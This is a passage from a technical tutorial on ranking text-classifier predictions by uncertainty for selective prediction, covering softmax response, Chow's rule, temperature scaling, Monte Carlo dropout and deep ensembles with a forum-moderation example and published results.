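The classifier assigns nearly all of message A's probability to two sports and barely favors one over the other. For message C, one label leads clearly and the other two share the remaining probability. A is riskier than C by SR and margin, but C is riskier by entropy, because entropy rises when probability spreads over more labels, even if none of them comes close to the leader. SR and margin rank A and B differently, since B has the highest SR but A has the narrower gap between its top two labels.

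The differences are often small. On the medical study's task with 363 possible diagnoses, softmax response, margin and entropy scored 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37, all from a single trained model.

### Chow's rule

If the probabilities are right, message A has a 50% chance of being mislabeled and message C has a 45% chance. An operator who can send only one of them to a person should send A, which is the choice under SR but not under entropy.

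The same reasoning applies to a whole day's posts. Suppose the forum keeps the classifier's label on 900 of 1,000 posts. Each label has a probability of 1 − p₁, its SR value, of being wrong, so the expected number of errors among those 900 is the sum of their SR values. That sum is smallest when the forum keeps the labels on the 900 posts with the lowest SR. The same holds for any number of posts, so SR gives the lowest expected selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the lowest expected AURC.

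C. K. Chow stated the matching decision rule in 1970. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and withholding an answer carries a penalty of *c*, the best policy is to answer when 1 − p₁ is below *c* and to withhold otherwise. With *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers only when its top probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold the top probability is on. The classifier would answer whether its top probability was 0.88 or 0.96.

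Entropy suits someone who will use the full set of probabilities, for example to forecast how many messages fall under each topic. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule for losses in general, replacing each input's chance of error with its expected loss. One such loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the classifier's probabilities are right, the expected value of this loss is the entropy, so entropy is the best ranking for it. SR is the better starting point for a moderator who wants as few wrong labels as possible.

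The ranking changes when some types of error do more harm than others, as when missing a toxic post does ten times as much harm as removing a harmless one.

| Probability of toxic | SR | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.98 | leave, 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.90 | remove, 0.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | remove, 0.5 |
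| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.10 | remove, 0.1 |

A moderator reduces expected cost the most by reading the post with a toxicity probability of 0.10, although SR ranks the one at 0.50 first. The posts at 0.10 and 0.90 have the same SR, but the first has nine times the expected cost. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to unequal costs by computing the expected cost of each possible label and withholding a decision when the lowest exceeds the cost of a review. If every type of error has the same cost, SR remains the right ranking, and the size of that cost affects only the threshold. Margin and entropy don't help with unequal costs, because with two labels they rank the posts exactly as SR does.

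All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody knows them exactly in practice. But ranking only requires that predictions with a higher top probability are correct more often, so overstating every probability in the same way does no harm.

Errors in confidence do more damage when they differ between classes. If a classifier is overconfident when it predicts "toxic" but not when it predicts "harmless", SR ranks false alarms as safer than they are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Chow's argument makes SR the best choice when the probabilities are correct, but fine-tuned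 networks often produce incorrect ones, so margin or entropy can beat SR on some datasets with many labels.

### Why the probabilities run high

Much of the overconfidence comes from training. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, and it never reaches zero. For a toxic training comment with logits of 2.0 for toxic and 0.5 for non-toxic, the probability of the true label is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Doubling both logits raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05, and doubling them again gives 0.998 and 0.002, all without changing the predicted label. A large pre-trained transformer can learn nearly every label in a small training set, and after that it can reduce the loss mainly by making the logits larger. It then gives some new texts the wrong label with equally large logits.

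Hendrycks and Gimpel also point to the softmax function, whose exponentials grow so quickly that a modest change in the logits can move a probability close to 1. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 0.91. They also cite the high average confidence of wrong predictions, such as 0.74 on film reviews, but that figure is weaker evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be confident when it is wrong. One that gave every review a confidence of 0.88 would be wrong on 12% of them.

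### What temperature scaling can reorder

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, T, which developers usually fit on held-out labelled texts. A T above 1 counters overconfidence. With T = 2, the logits 2.0 and 0.5 become 1.0 and 0.25, and the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.82 to 0.68.

When there are only two labels, dividing the logits by a single positive constant T cannot reorder texts, because the top probability becomes 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), which rises with the gap d between the logits. Vector scaling, which gives each label its own multiplier and offset, can reorder texts even with two labels.

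Messages A and C show what can happen with three classes. Setting T = 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to sum to one.

| | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Message C | 0.55 | 0.44 |

By SR, message A is riskier than message C before temperature scaling but less risky afterwards. Raising the temperature increases the probabilities of the least likely labels most in relative terms. Message C has two moderately unlikely competing labels that both gain probability, while A's third label is so unlikely that its probability stays small even after scaling.

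Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls it disturbing, because anyone could report a better or worse AURC by multiplying the logits by a constant, without changing any label. Rabanser and Papernot consider the effect minor and argue that two texts swap places in the ranking only at isolated temperatures, when their logits happen to match in a particular way. But the two texts stay swapped once the temperature has passed that point, which weakens the argument. Their measurements are better evidence that the effect is small, though they come from photographs rather than text.

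In practice, it is best to measure how temperature scaling affects AURC. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports AURC separately for raw and scaled probabilities for this reason. Cattelan and Silva choose the temperature that gives the lowest AURC on held-out data instead of the one that gives the best probabilities. This search doesn't help when there are only two labels, because changing the temperature then leaves AURC the same.

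Some other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all confidences within an interval with one value, so texts in the same interval are tied and the choice among them is effectively random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning or vector scaling for selective prediction, citing work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both consistently lowered AUROC.

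### Scores from the raw logits

Some scores use the logits directly instead of the softmax output. The maximum logit is the largest logit, and the logit margin is the gap between the two largest. Higher values of either indicate a more certain prediction. Cattelan and Silva note that temperature scaling doesn't change how either score ranks texts, because it divides every text's logits by the same number. If the logits are multiplied by a very large constant, SR's ranking approaches that of the logit margin, because the runner-up then has nearly all of the probability not assigned to the top label. With two labels, SR and the logit margin always rank texts identically.

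The maximum logit can give a different ranking even with two labels. Logits of 2.0 and 0.5 produce the same probabilities as 12.0 and 10.5, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. That shared offset might contain useful information, such as how strongly the text matches anything the classifier has learned, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) treat the exponentials of the logits as amounts of evidence for each label and show that a standard softmax classifier can be described this way. But its usual loss depends only on each label's share of the evidence, so two networks with equal losses can have very different amounts of total evidence. Whether the maximum logit improves on SR therefore has to be tested for each classifier.

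### Unfamiliar texts far from the boundary

Every score so far depends only on the logits, which keep only a small part of the information in the hidden representation. Suppose that representation had two numbers instead of 768, and the gap between the toxic and harmless logits were twice the first number. The second number would then have no effect on the prediction. Suppose also that the toxic training comments cluster around (1, 0) and the harmless ones around (−1, 0). A new comment at (1, 0) has a logit gap of 2 and a toxicity probability of 0.88. A Nigerian Pidgin greeting at (3, 8) is far from all the training comments, but its logit gap is 6 and its toxicity probability is 0.998. SR, margin and entropy therefore all rank the greeting's prediction as more reliable, whatever the softmax temperature.

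A greeting that landed at (0, 8) would have a probability of 0.5, and all three scores would flag it. Whether they flag an unfamiliar text therefore depends on where it falls relative to the boundary between the labels. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, unfamiliar texts often happened to get low top probabilities. Their film-review classifier was less confident on reviews of other products, with a mean top probability of 0.62, and the top probability separated those reviews from correctly labelled film reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. The top probability worked much less well when a network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text was given weblogs. Its mean there was 0.93, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

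A score can reliably recognise the greeting at (3, 8) only if it uses information that the logits lack, such as the greeting's distance from the training comments or the predictions of a differently trained classifier.

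## Monte Carlo dropout and its cheaper variants

Getting predictions from a second classifier normally means training one. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout is a rough substitute that uses the classifier a developer already has. It has four steps:

1. Switch dropout back on in the fine-tuned classifier.
2. Run the same text through it T times. Each pass sets a different random selection of internal values to zero, so the probabilities vary from pass to pass.
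3. Store the probabilities in a table with one row per pass and one column per label.
4. Reduce the table to a single uncertainty score.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no retraining and no extra storage for weights, but T passes through the whole network take about T times as much computation as a single pass.

### Four passes over two posts

Suppose a forum's classifier makes four passes over each of two posts. It gives post X a toxicity probability of 0.6 every time. It gives post Y 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 for both. The usual scores are:

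- Sampled maximum probability (SMP): one minus the highest average probability
- Entropy of the mean: the entropy of the average probabilities
- Probability variance (PV): the variance of each label's probability across the passes, averaged over the labels
- BALD: the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of the single passes

| | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|
| SMP | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.673 | 0.673 |
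| Average entropy of the passes | 0.673 | 0.468 |
| PV | 0 | 0.09 |
| BALD | 0 | 0.205 |

Every pass over post Y gives a probability 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09 for "toxic" and the same for "harmless". The passes at 0.9 have an entropy of 0.325 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), and those at 0.3 have 0.611, for an average of 0.468. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average prediction gives a BALD score of 0.673 − 0.468 = 0.205.

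SMP and the entropy of the mean measure total uncertainty, so they don't distinguish the two posts. With two labels, the two scores also rank any set of posts identically, for the same reason that softmax response (SR) and entropy do. PV and BALD measure only disagreement between passes. BALD subtracts the average entropy of the passes, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, from the total, and the remainder represents epistemic uncertainty.

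In their 2022 comparison, Vazhentsev and colleagues label the scores differently, describing SMP and PV as measures of epistemic uncertainty that ignore ambiguity, and BALD as a measure of total uncertainty. Post X is a counterexample for SMP and BALD. Its passes agree completely, but its SMP is 0.4, and its BALD is zero even though the classifier is far from sure of the label. The mislabelling does not affect the comparison's results, because its formulas are the standard ones.

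If the average probabilities are right, each post has a 40% chance of a wrong label, and SMP is the better score by Chow's argument. PV and BALD would give post X the same score as a post with a probability of 0.99 on every pass. This suits active learning, the purpose BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is named for, because the classifier learns little from another label for an ambiguous remark. It doesn't suit moderation, because a moderator needs to see post X.

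Real passes never agree as perfectly as those over post X, so PV and BALD are more useful than the example suggests. Dropout disturbs the logits of every text, and the softmax turns the same disturbance into a larger change in probability near the boundary between labels. If the logit gap moves 0.5 above and below zero, the probability moves between 0.38 and 0.62, and PV is 0.015. The same movement around a gap of 4.6 shifts the probability only between 0.984 and 0.994, and PV is 0.00003. PV therefore partly measures how close a text is to the boundary, as SR does.

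BALD gives more weight than PV to disagreement among confident predictions. Two passes that give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same PV, 0.01, as two that give 0.79 and 0.99, but BALD is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.06 for the second.

### The Bayesian reading and its critics

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the procedure a theoretical justification. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights given the training data, and its prediction is the average over that distribution. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, in which random columns of the trained weight matrices are set to zero. They show that ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights fits this distribution to the posterior of a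 deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts probabilities on functions. Each pass then draws one network from the approximate posterior, and averaging T passes approximates the Bayesian prediction.

They also explain why this should help with unfamiliar inputs, which can get an extreme probability from a single fitted function. Many functions may fit the training data about equally well but diverge beyond it, and averaging their softmax outputs gives a less extreme probability. The method would flag the Nigerian Pidgin greeting, which had a toxicity probability of 0.998, only if some passes gave it a much lower value.

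The main objection is that the spread of the passes does not shrink as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a simple version. If a developer copies every training example ten times, the average loss for any set of weights stays the same, so training has the same best solution and dropout produces the same spread. A posterior that treated the copies as new evidence would become narrower. Osband and colleagues admit that the case is somewhat contrived, since new examples, unlike copies, would change the weights and might change the spread too. But the developer still sets the dropout rate by hand, regardless of the amount of data, although later methods tune it from the data. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, analyzed a simple network and found that the variance depended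 on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the predicted value, but not on the number of training examples or the noise in them.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, add that dropout can produce only a finite set of networks. In their regression test with ten weights, switching each weight on or off gives 1,024 possible models. None of these is the true model, so the approximate posterior assigns it zero probability. They conclude that the method changes the Bayesian model instead of approximating it. This is a serious problem for reading the spread as a posterior, but it matters less for selective prediction, which only requires riskier texts to get higher scores. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar distinction. In its experiments, MC dropout squeezed BALD values into a narrow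 range, which might still be good enough when only their relative size matters.

MC dropout can also rank inputs in the wrong order, which is more damaging for selective prediction. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted small networks to noisy points from a known curve and left a gap in the middle of the training data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. MC dropout's variance stayed almost constant everywhere, and a test in two dimensions gave the same result. The variance grew in the gap only when they combined networks trained from different random starting weights, which is a kind of ensemble. These were toy regression problems, and a fine-tuned transformer could behave differently, but the results are a reason not to count on MC dropout to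 flag the Pidgin greeting.

### How many passes, and at what dropout rate

More passes reduce the random error in a score only slowly, because the error in an average probability falls in inverse proportion to the square root of T. If single passes vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, as for post Y, the average of 20 passes has a standard error of 0.07 and the average of 50 has one of 0.04. For a post whose passes vary by only 0.05, the standard error is 0.01 after 20 passes. Because of this random error, two runs of the method can send slightly different sets of posts to the moderators unless the software reuses the same masks (the selections of values that dropout sets to zero in each pass).

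Published experiments on text mostly use 10 to 50 passes. Holm, Wright and Augenstein chose 50 in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) after comparing the macro-F1 of averaged predictions on newsgroup messages with different numbers of passes. Macro-F1 rose from 0.82 with one pass to 0.86 with ten, then showed no further trend up to 1,000. Macro-F1 measures the quality of the predicted labels, and ranking by PV or BALD may need more passes than producing stable labels.

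The usual dropout rate is the one from training, typically 0.1, because the network has learned to work with that share of its values missing. A rate of zero would make all passes identical, while a very high one would ruin the predictions. The best rate can differ between datasets. In image experiments, *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) used 0.1 for a set of small photographs, but that rate performed badly on a much larger collection, where 0.05 worked better.

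### All layers or only the last

In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) tested which dropout layers need to be on. Their main base model was ELECTRA, a successor to BERT pre-trained to detect replaced words instead of filling in hidden ones. The middle-sized version has 37 dropout layers. They fine-tuned it on three two-label tasks: SST-2 (film reviews, with only 2% of the training data), MRPC (paraphrases) and CoLA (grammar). For each task they trained three classifiers and ran five repeats per classifier, each with 20 random passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. The table gives SR's AUROC for separating errors from correct predictions, and each variant's difference from it.

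| Score | Dropout on in | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | no layer | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.787 |
| SMP | last layer | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| PV | last layer | −0.019 | −0.030 | −0.014 |
| BALD | last layer | −0.050 | −0.056 | −0.039 |
| SMP | all layers | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.032 |
| PV | all layers | +0.047 | +0.072 | +0.029 |
| BALD | all layers | +0.052 | +0.075 | +0.028 |

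Plain MC dropout beat softmax response only when every dropout layer was on. The same was true of DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, although the gains were only 0.006 to 0.024. Shelmanov and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so their results don't show whether half the layers would be enough.

A plausible explanation for the last-layer results is that the last dropout layer sits just before the final multiplication by weights, so its noise scatters the logits around the values they would have without dropout. Averaging the passes mostly cancels this noise, so SMP ranks texts almost as SR does. PV and BALD then largely measure the size of the individual terms summed to produce each logit, which is a weak indicator of whether the label is right. Dropout in earlier layers changes how the network combines the words of the text, so the passes can produce different hidden representations.

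With dropout active in all layers, PV and BALD detected errors better than SMP on SST-2 and MRPC, and all three scores did about equally well on CoLA. SMP should have had the advantage because it measures total uncertainty, which suits error detection better. PV and BALD may have done better partly because they also tend to be high near the decision boundary.

### Choosing which values to drop

Applying dropout only in the last layer takes little compute, because the software runs the rest of the network once and repeats only the last step, which involves less than 1% of the weights. Shelmanov and colleagues therefore tried to make last-layer dropout work by choosing the masks more carefully. Random masks tend to produce similar predictions because many of the network's neurons (the units that hold its internal values) carry overlapping information, so when dropout removes one, another still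 supplies almost the same signal.

They sampled masks with a determinantal point process (DPP), a method for drawing varied subsets of a collection. It starts from the matrix C of correlations between the neurons' values on the training texts. The probability of keeping exactly the set S of neurons is

P(S) = det(C_S) / det(C + I)

where C_S contains only the rows and columns of the neurons in S, and I is the identity matrix. For two neurons with correlation *r*, the determinant on top is 1 − *r*². It is 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9, so a mask that keeps just two uncorrelated neurons is about five times as likely as one that keeps just two strongly correlated ones. A DPP mask usually keeps fewer than half of the neurons, so Shelmanov and colleagues combined several masks for each pass until enough neurons were active, from about 30% on SST-2 to about 80%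 on MRPC.

With ELECTRA, DPP masks in the last layer raised AUROC over SR by up to 0.032 on SST-2 and 0.021 on MRPC, but lowered it on CoLA by 0.004 to 0.020, depending on the score. The gains varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.031. Shelmanov and colleagues used a different share of active neurons for each task with ELECTRA. They don't explain how they chose these shares and measured AUROC on the validation data, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

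Vazhentsev and colleagues extended the method in their 2022 comparison. They generated 100 DPP masks and then selected a varied subset, 50 for text classification, in one of two ways. The first applies a DPP to the masks themselves, so that the chosen masks keep different neurons. The second runs the classifier on film reviews from another dataset and picks the masks with the highest PV on those reviews.

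With more than half of the neurons missing, a pass can give badly scaled probabilities, so the method also fits a separate temperature for each mask on held-out texts. Temperature scaling can't change how a single two-label classifier ranks texts, but scaling each pass before averaging can, because it changes how much each pass contributes to the average.

Vazhentsev and colleagues report benefits from both additions, but the method as a whole improved little on SR when they trained ELECTRA in the ordinary way. Using the best score for each method, they found that it lowered AURC by 2% on MRPC, 10% on SST-2 and 3% on CoLA, compared with 37%, 28% and 13% for full MC dropout. All three gains from the selected masks are smaller than the standard deviation of SR's result over six training runs, so the evidence that the masks help is weak.

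The computational saving is much clearer. Vazhentsev and colleagues, citing the earlier experiments, put the overhead of the DPP variants at less than 0.5% of that of full MC dropout. In those experiments, 20 passes with DPP masks added 0.26 seconds to the SST-2 run, while 20 full passes added 62 seconds, a ratio of 0.4%. This percentage compares two overheads, but relative to one ordinary run of the classifier, the DPP masks added 8 to 10%. Nearly all of the saving comes from restricting dropout to the last layer, because plain random masks there were slightly faster than DPP masks.

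### Softmax against last-layer dropout

Holm and colleagues tested whether an efficient form of MC dropout is worth the computation it takes. They used five datasets: messages from 20 newsgroups, Amazon reviews with one to five stars, film reviews from IMDb, SST-2, and Wikipedia sentences that may need a citation. Their classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design that detects patterns in short stretches of text. One version used word vectors from BERT and the other used GloVe, a fixed table with one vector per word. They kept only the last dropout layer on and ran 50 passes at a dropout rate of 0.5.

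Holm and colleagues mainly measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence across bins, weighted by bin size. With BERT vectors, the calibration errors of softmax and MC dropout differed by less than 0.01 on all five datasets. When they added random noise to the BERT vectors of the newsgroup messages, softmax became much more overconfident than MC dropout. Both findings concern calibration, so neither shows which method is better at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones.

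A second test is closer to selective prediction. Holm and colleagues withheld the least certain predictions and computed macro-F1 on the rest. One of their MC scores, dropout entropy, counts how many passes vote for each label and takes the entropy of the vote shares. (For post X the vote is 4 to 0 and the score is zero. For post Y it is 2 to 2, and the score takes its highest possible value.) The results for newsgroup messages with BERT vectors were:

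| Share withheld | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one pass | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Dropout entropy | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Averaged softmax | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.949 |

Softmax did best at every level. With GloVe vectors, dropout entropy was ahead by 0.0004 to 0.0014, practically a tie. The bottom row probably isn't SMP. Averaged softmax probabilities should rank texts much as a single pass does, as they did for Shelmanov and colleagues, but this row almost matches another score in the paper, based on the variance of the final layer's outputs. The paper's formula also gives one average per label, without specifying how these become a single score.

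Softmax and dropout entropy scored almost the same, which fits the earlier finding that last-layer dropout does not improve on SR. This result can't be generalized to dropout in all layers, which Holm and colleagues acknowledge might do better.

### Using the spread inside the network

A recent variant feeds the disagreement between passes back into the network. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, keep dropout on and measure how much each token's initial vector varies over the passes so far. Attention scores determine how much each token takes from every other token, and the next pass multiplies them by exp(−λU), where U is the token's variation and λ is a fixed constant. The first pass runs without the adjustment. After ten passes, the method averages the logits and computes the softmax from the result. (Averaging logits instead of probabilities would give post Y a toxicity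 probability of 0.66 instead of 0.60.)

Hossain and colleagues' default setting uses the variation of the token that is receiving information and shrinks all of that token's attention scores by the same factor. The token then spreads its attention more evenly over the text, whether or not the other tokens are stable. This differs slightly from their description of the method as reducing the influence of unstable tokens. Another setting they tested does target unstable source tokens, but it sharply reduced accuracy on one of three datasets.

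According to the abstract, the uncertainty estimates are more informative for selective prediction, but the AURC results, all from BERT, don't support this. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the SQuAD 2.0 task is to decide whether a passage answers a question. The other four test sets come from different sources than the training data.

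| Test set | SR | MC dropout | UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.1446 | 0.1478 | 0.1483 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.3186 | 0.3150 | 0.3177 |
| SNLI | 0.1772 | 0.1752 | 0.1792 |
| IMDb | 0.0640 | 0.0695 | 0.0694 |
| HANS | 0.5287 | 0.5322 | 0.5385 |
| ANLI | 0.7130 | 0.7141 | 0.7130 |

UAT-LITE is worse than plain MC dropout on four of the six sets and better by about 0.001 or less on the other two. It beats SR only on SQuAD 2.0. The last two rows are weak evidence about any of the methods, because SR's AURC there is higher than the classifier's error rate (0.52 on HANS and 0.69 on ANLI), so SR ranks predictions worse than chance.

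Part of the difference arises because both dropout methods changed some predicted labels. On IMDb, accuracy fell from 82.8% with a single pass to 82.0% with MC dropout and 81.9% with UAT-LITE. Normalised AURC, calculated from the reported accuracies, is 0.69 for SR and 0.68 for both dropout methods. On SNLI it is 0.54 for SR and 0.55 for both. The three methods therefore rank errors almost equally well on these two sets, although the dropout methods need ten passes.

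Hossain and colleagues base their case for selective prediction mainly on results at fixed confidence thresholds. On MNLI, UAT-LITE answered 32% of inputs at a confidence above 0.9, compared with 18% for a single pass with temperature scaling. But only 89% of those UAT-LITE answers were correct, compared with 94% for the single pass. A method can raise its coverage at a fixed threshold by assigning higher confidence, so a fair comparison of selective risk would set each method's threshold to give the same coverage.

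## Deep ensembles and cheaper ways to get several models

Every pass of MC dropout uses the same trained weights with some values missing. A deep ensemble runs several separately trained classifiers instead. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the method as a short recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. For a fine-tuned transformer, it has four steps:

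1. Fine-tune about five copies of one base model on the full training set, each with a different random seed. The seed determines the classification layer's starting weights, the order of the examples and the dropout masks used in training.
2. Run each new text through all the copies, with dropout off.
3. Average their probabilities and choose the label with the highest average.
4. Compute SMP from the average, or PV or BALD from the spread, exactly as for dropout passes.

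Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also describe a measure of disagreement that sums the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each member's probabilities from the ensemble average. For M members, this sum equals M times BALD, so the two rank texts identically.

Their classification evidence comes entirely from images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the first few networks provided most of the benefit.

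| Networks | Error rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Five copies of the smaller original BERT have about 550 million weights instead of 110 million, and training them takes five times the computation. But labelling a text takes only five passes, compared with the 20 that Shelmanov and colleagues used for MC dropout.

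Five values give only a rough estimate of spread. If the members' probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance, compared with 32% for 20 values. SMP uses only the average, so having few members affects it less than it affects PV and BALD.

### Better labels or a better ranking

Averaging can change both the predicted labels and the ranking, and the ImageNet figures don't separate these effects. Part of the improvement in log loss was certain in advance, because the log loss of an averaged probability is never higher than the average of the members' log losses. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the true label, their losses average 0.65, but the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Averaging can lower accuracy, however. If three members of a two-label classifier assign probabilities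 of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 to the true label, two of them are right but the average is wrong.

An evaluator can separate the effects by swapping the labels and the scores separately. The invented example below uses the earlier forum, where moderators can read 100 of the 1,000 posts made each day.

| Labels from | Score from | Total errors | Errors among the 100 reviewed | Selective risk at 90% coverage |
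|---|---|---|---|---|
| one copy | that copy (SR) | 80 | 40 | 4.4% |
| one copy | ensemble | 80 | 44 | 4.0% |
| ensemble | ensemble (SMP) | 70 | 38 | 3.6% |

Replacing only the score lowers selective risk from 4.4% to 4.0%, and replacing the labels as well lowers it to 3.6%, so about half of the gain comes from the ranking. If nearly all of it came from the labels, a larger base model might achieve the same gain with one pass.

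In the middle row, the ensemble's SMP is the wrong score when the ensemble and the single copy predict different labels. Suppose the copy predicts "toxic" and the ensemble's average probability of "toxic" is 0.3. The ensemble's SMP is then 0.3, but that is the uncertainty of its own label, "harmless". The score to use is 0.7, the ensemble's estimated chance that "toxic" is wrong.

An ensemble's apparent benefit also depends on which single model it is compared with. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, trained 50 classifiers on one set of medical images from different random starts. At a selective risk of 10%, the classifiers' coverage ranged from 56% to 69%. The baseline should therefore be the average result of all the members, since any one member could be unusually good or bad by chance.

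### Members that start from the same base model

An ensemble helps most when its members make different errors. Suppose that each member's logit gap contains an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error in the average of M members then has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Five members reduce the variance by 80% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, the total reduction can't exceed 10%, however many members are added.

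Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights, whereas fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model share all their starting weights except those in the classification layer. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, note that fine-tuning tends to leave the weights close to where they began, so changing the initial classification layer, the order of the training examples and the dropout masks produces little diversity. They cite experiments by Raffel and colleagues with the language model T5, in which ensembles fine-tuned from one pre-trained model were much less effective on many tasks than ensembles whose members had been pre-trained separately.

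Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 20 seeds and evaluated every possible ensemble of five. On the paraphrase task MRPC, accuracy rose from 83.5% for a single model to 84.3% for an ensemble. If they used the public validation set of 408 sentence pairs, that is three or four more pairs classified correctly.

Their diversity measures show that the members still shared many errors after a pruning method (described below) had made them more varied. On about 10% of MRPC's sentence pairs, one of two such members was right and the other wrong. Since each was wrong on about 16.5% of pairs, roughly 70% of one member's errors were also errors of the other, compared with 16.5% if the errors were independent. Some overlap is unavoidable because certain pairs are hard or have faulty labels, but members fine-tuned in the ordinary way overlapped even more.

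Shared errors also make the uncertainty scores less reliable. If all five copies learned to associate Nigerian Pidgin with toxicity from the same pre-training and the same American comments, they might all give the friendly greeting a toxicity probability of about 0.98. SMP would then be 0.02, and PV and BALD would be close to zero. The copies would agree because of their shared training, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the prediction is correct.

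Other results on text fit this explanation, although they measure accuracy and calibration instead of ranking. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, found that ensembles did little for calibration and suggest the shared starting weights as a reason. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, found that ensembles generally improved both accuracy and calibration, but brought no benefit for DistilBERT fine-tuned on comment toxicity and Amazon reviews.

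Ensembles did better in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022), which compared methods on reduced datasets in three languages. Pre-trained models and ensembles gave the best results overall, but these are separate groups of approaches, so the finding doesn't establish that an ensemble of five fine-tuned transformers is better than a single fine-tuned transformer.

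### Making the members differ

Bagging trains each member on a different random sample of the training data. A standard bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their image ensembles worse. Kobayashi and colleagues used a milder version, training each member on a random 90% of the examples. The table gives accuracy on MRPC in percent.

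| Members | Single model | Ensemble of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.48 | 84.34 | 0.86 |
| Bagging with 90% of the data | 82.87 | 84.19 | 1.32 |
| Pruning with random weight penalties | 83.53 | 85.05 | 1.52 |

Bagging increased the gain from averaging but weakened each member, so the ensemble finished slightly below the ordinary one.

The pruned members use different parts of the same base model. To create each member, the method fine-tunes the network, removes the 10% of weights closest to zero and resets the rest to their pre-trained values, then repeats these steps until 30% of the weights have been removed. A penalty on a random selection of weights helps make the removed weights differ between seeds. The final fine-tuning starts after pruning, so each member needs at least four training runs, and an ensemble of five needs at least 20.

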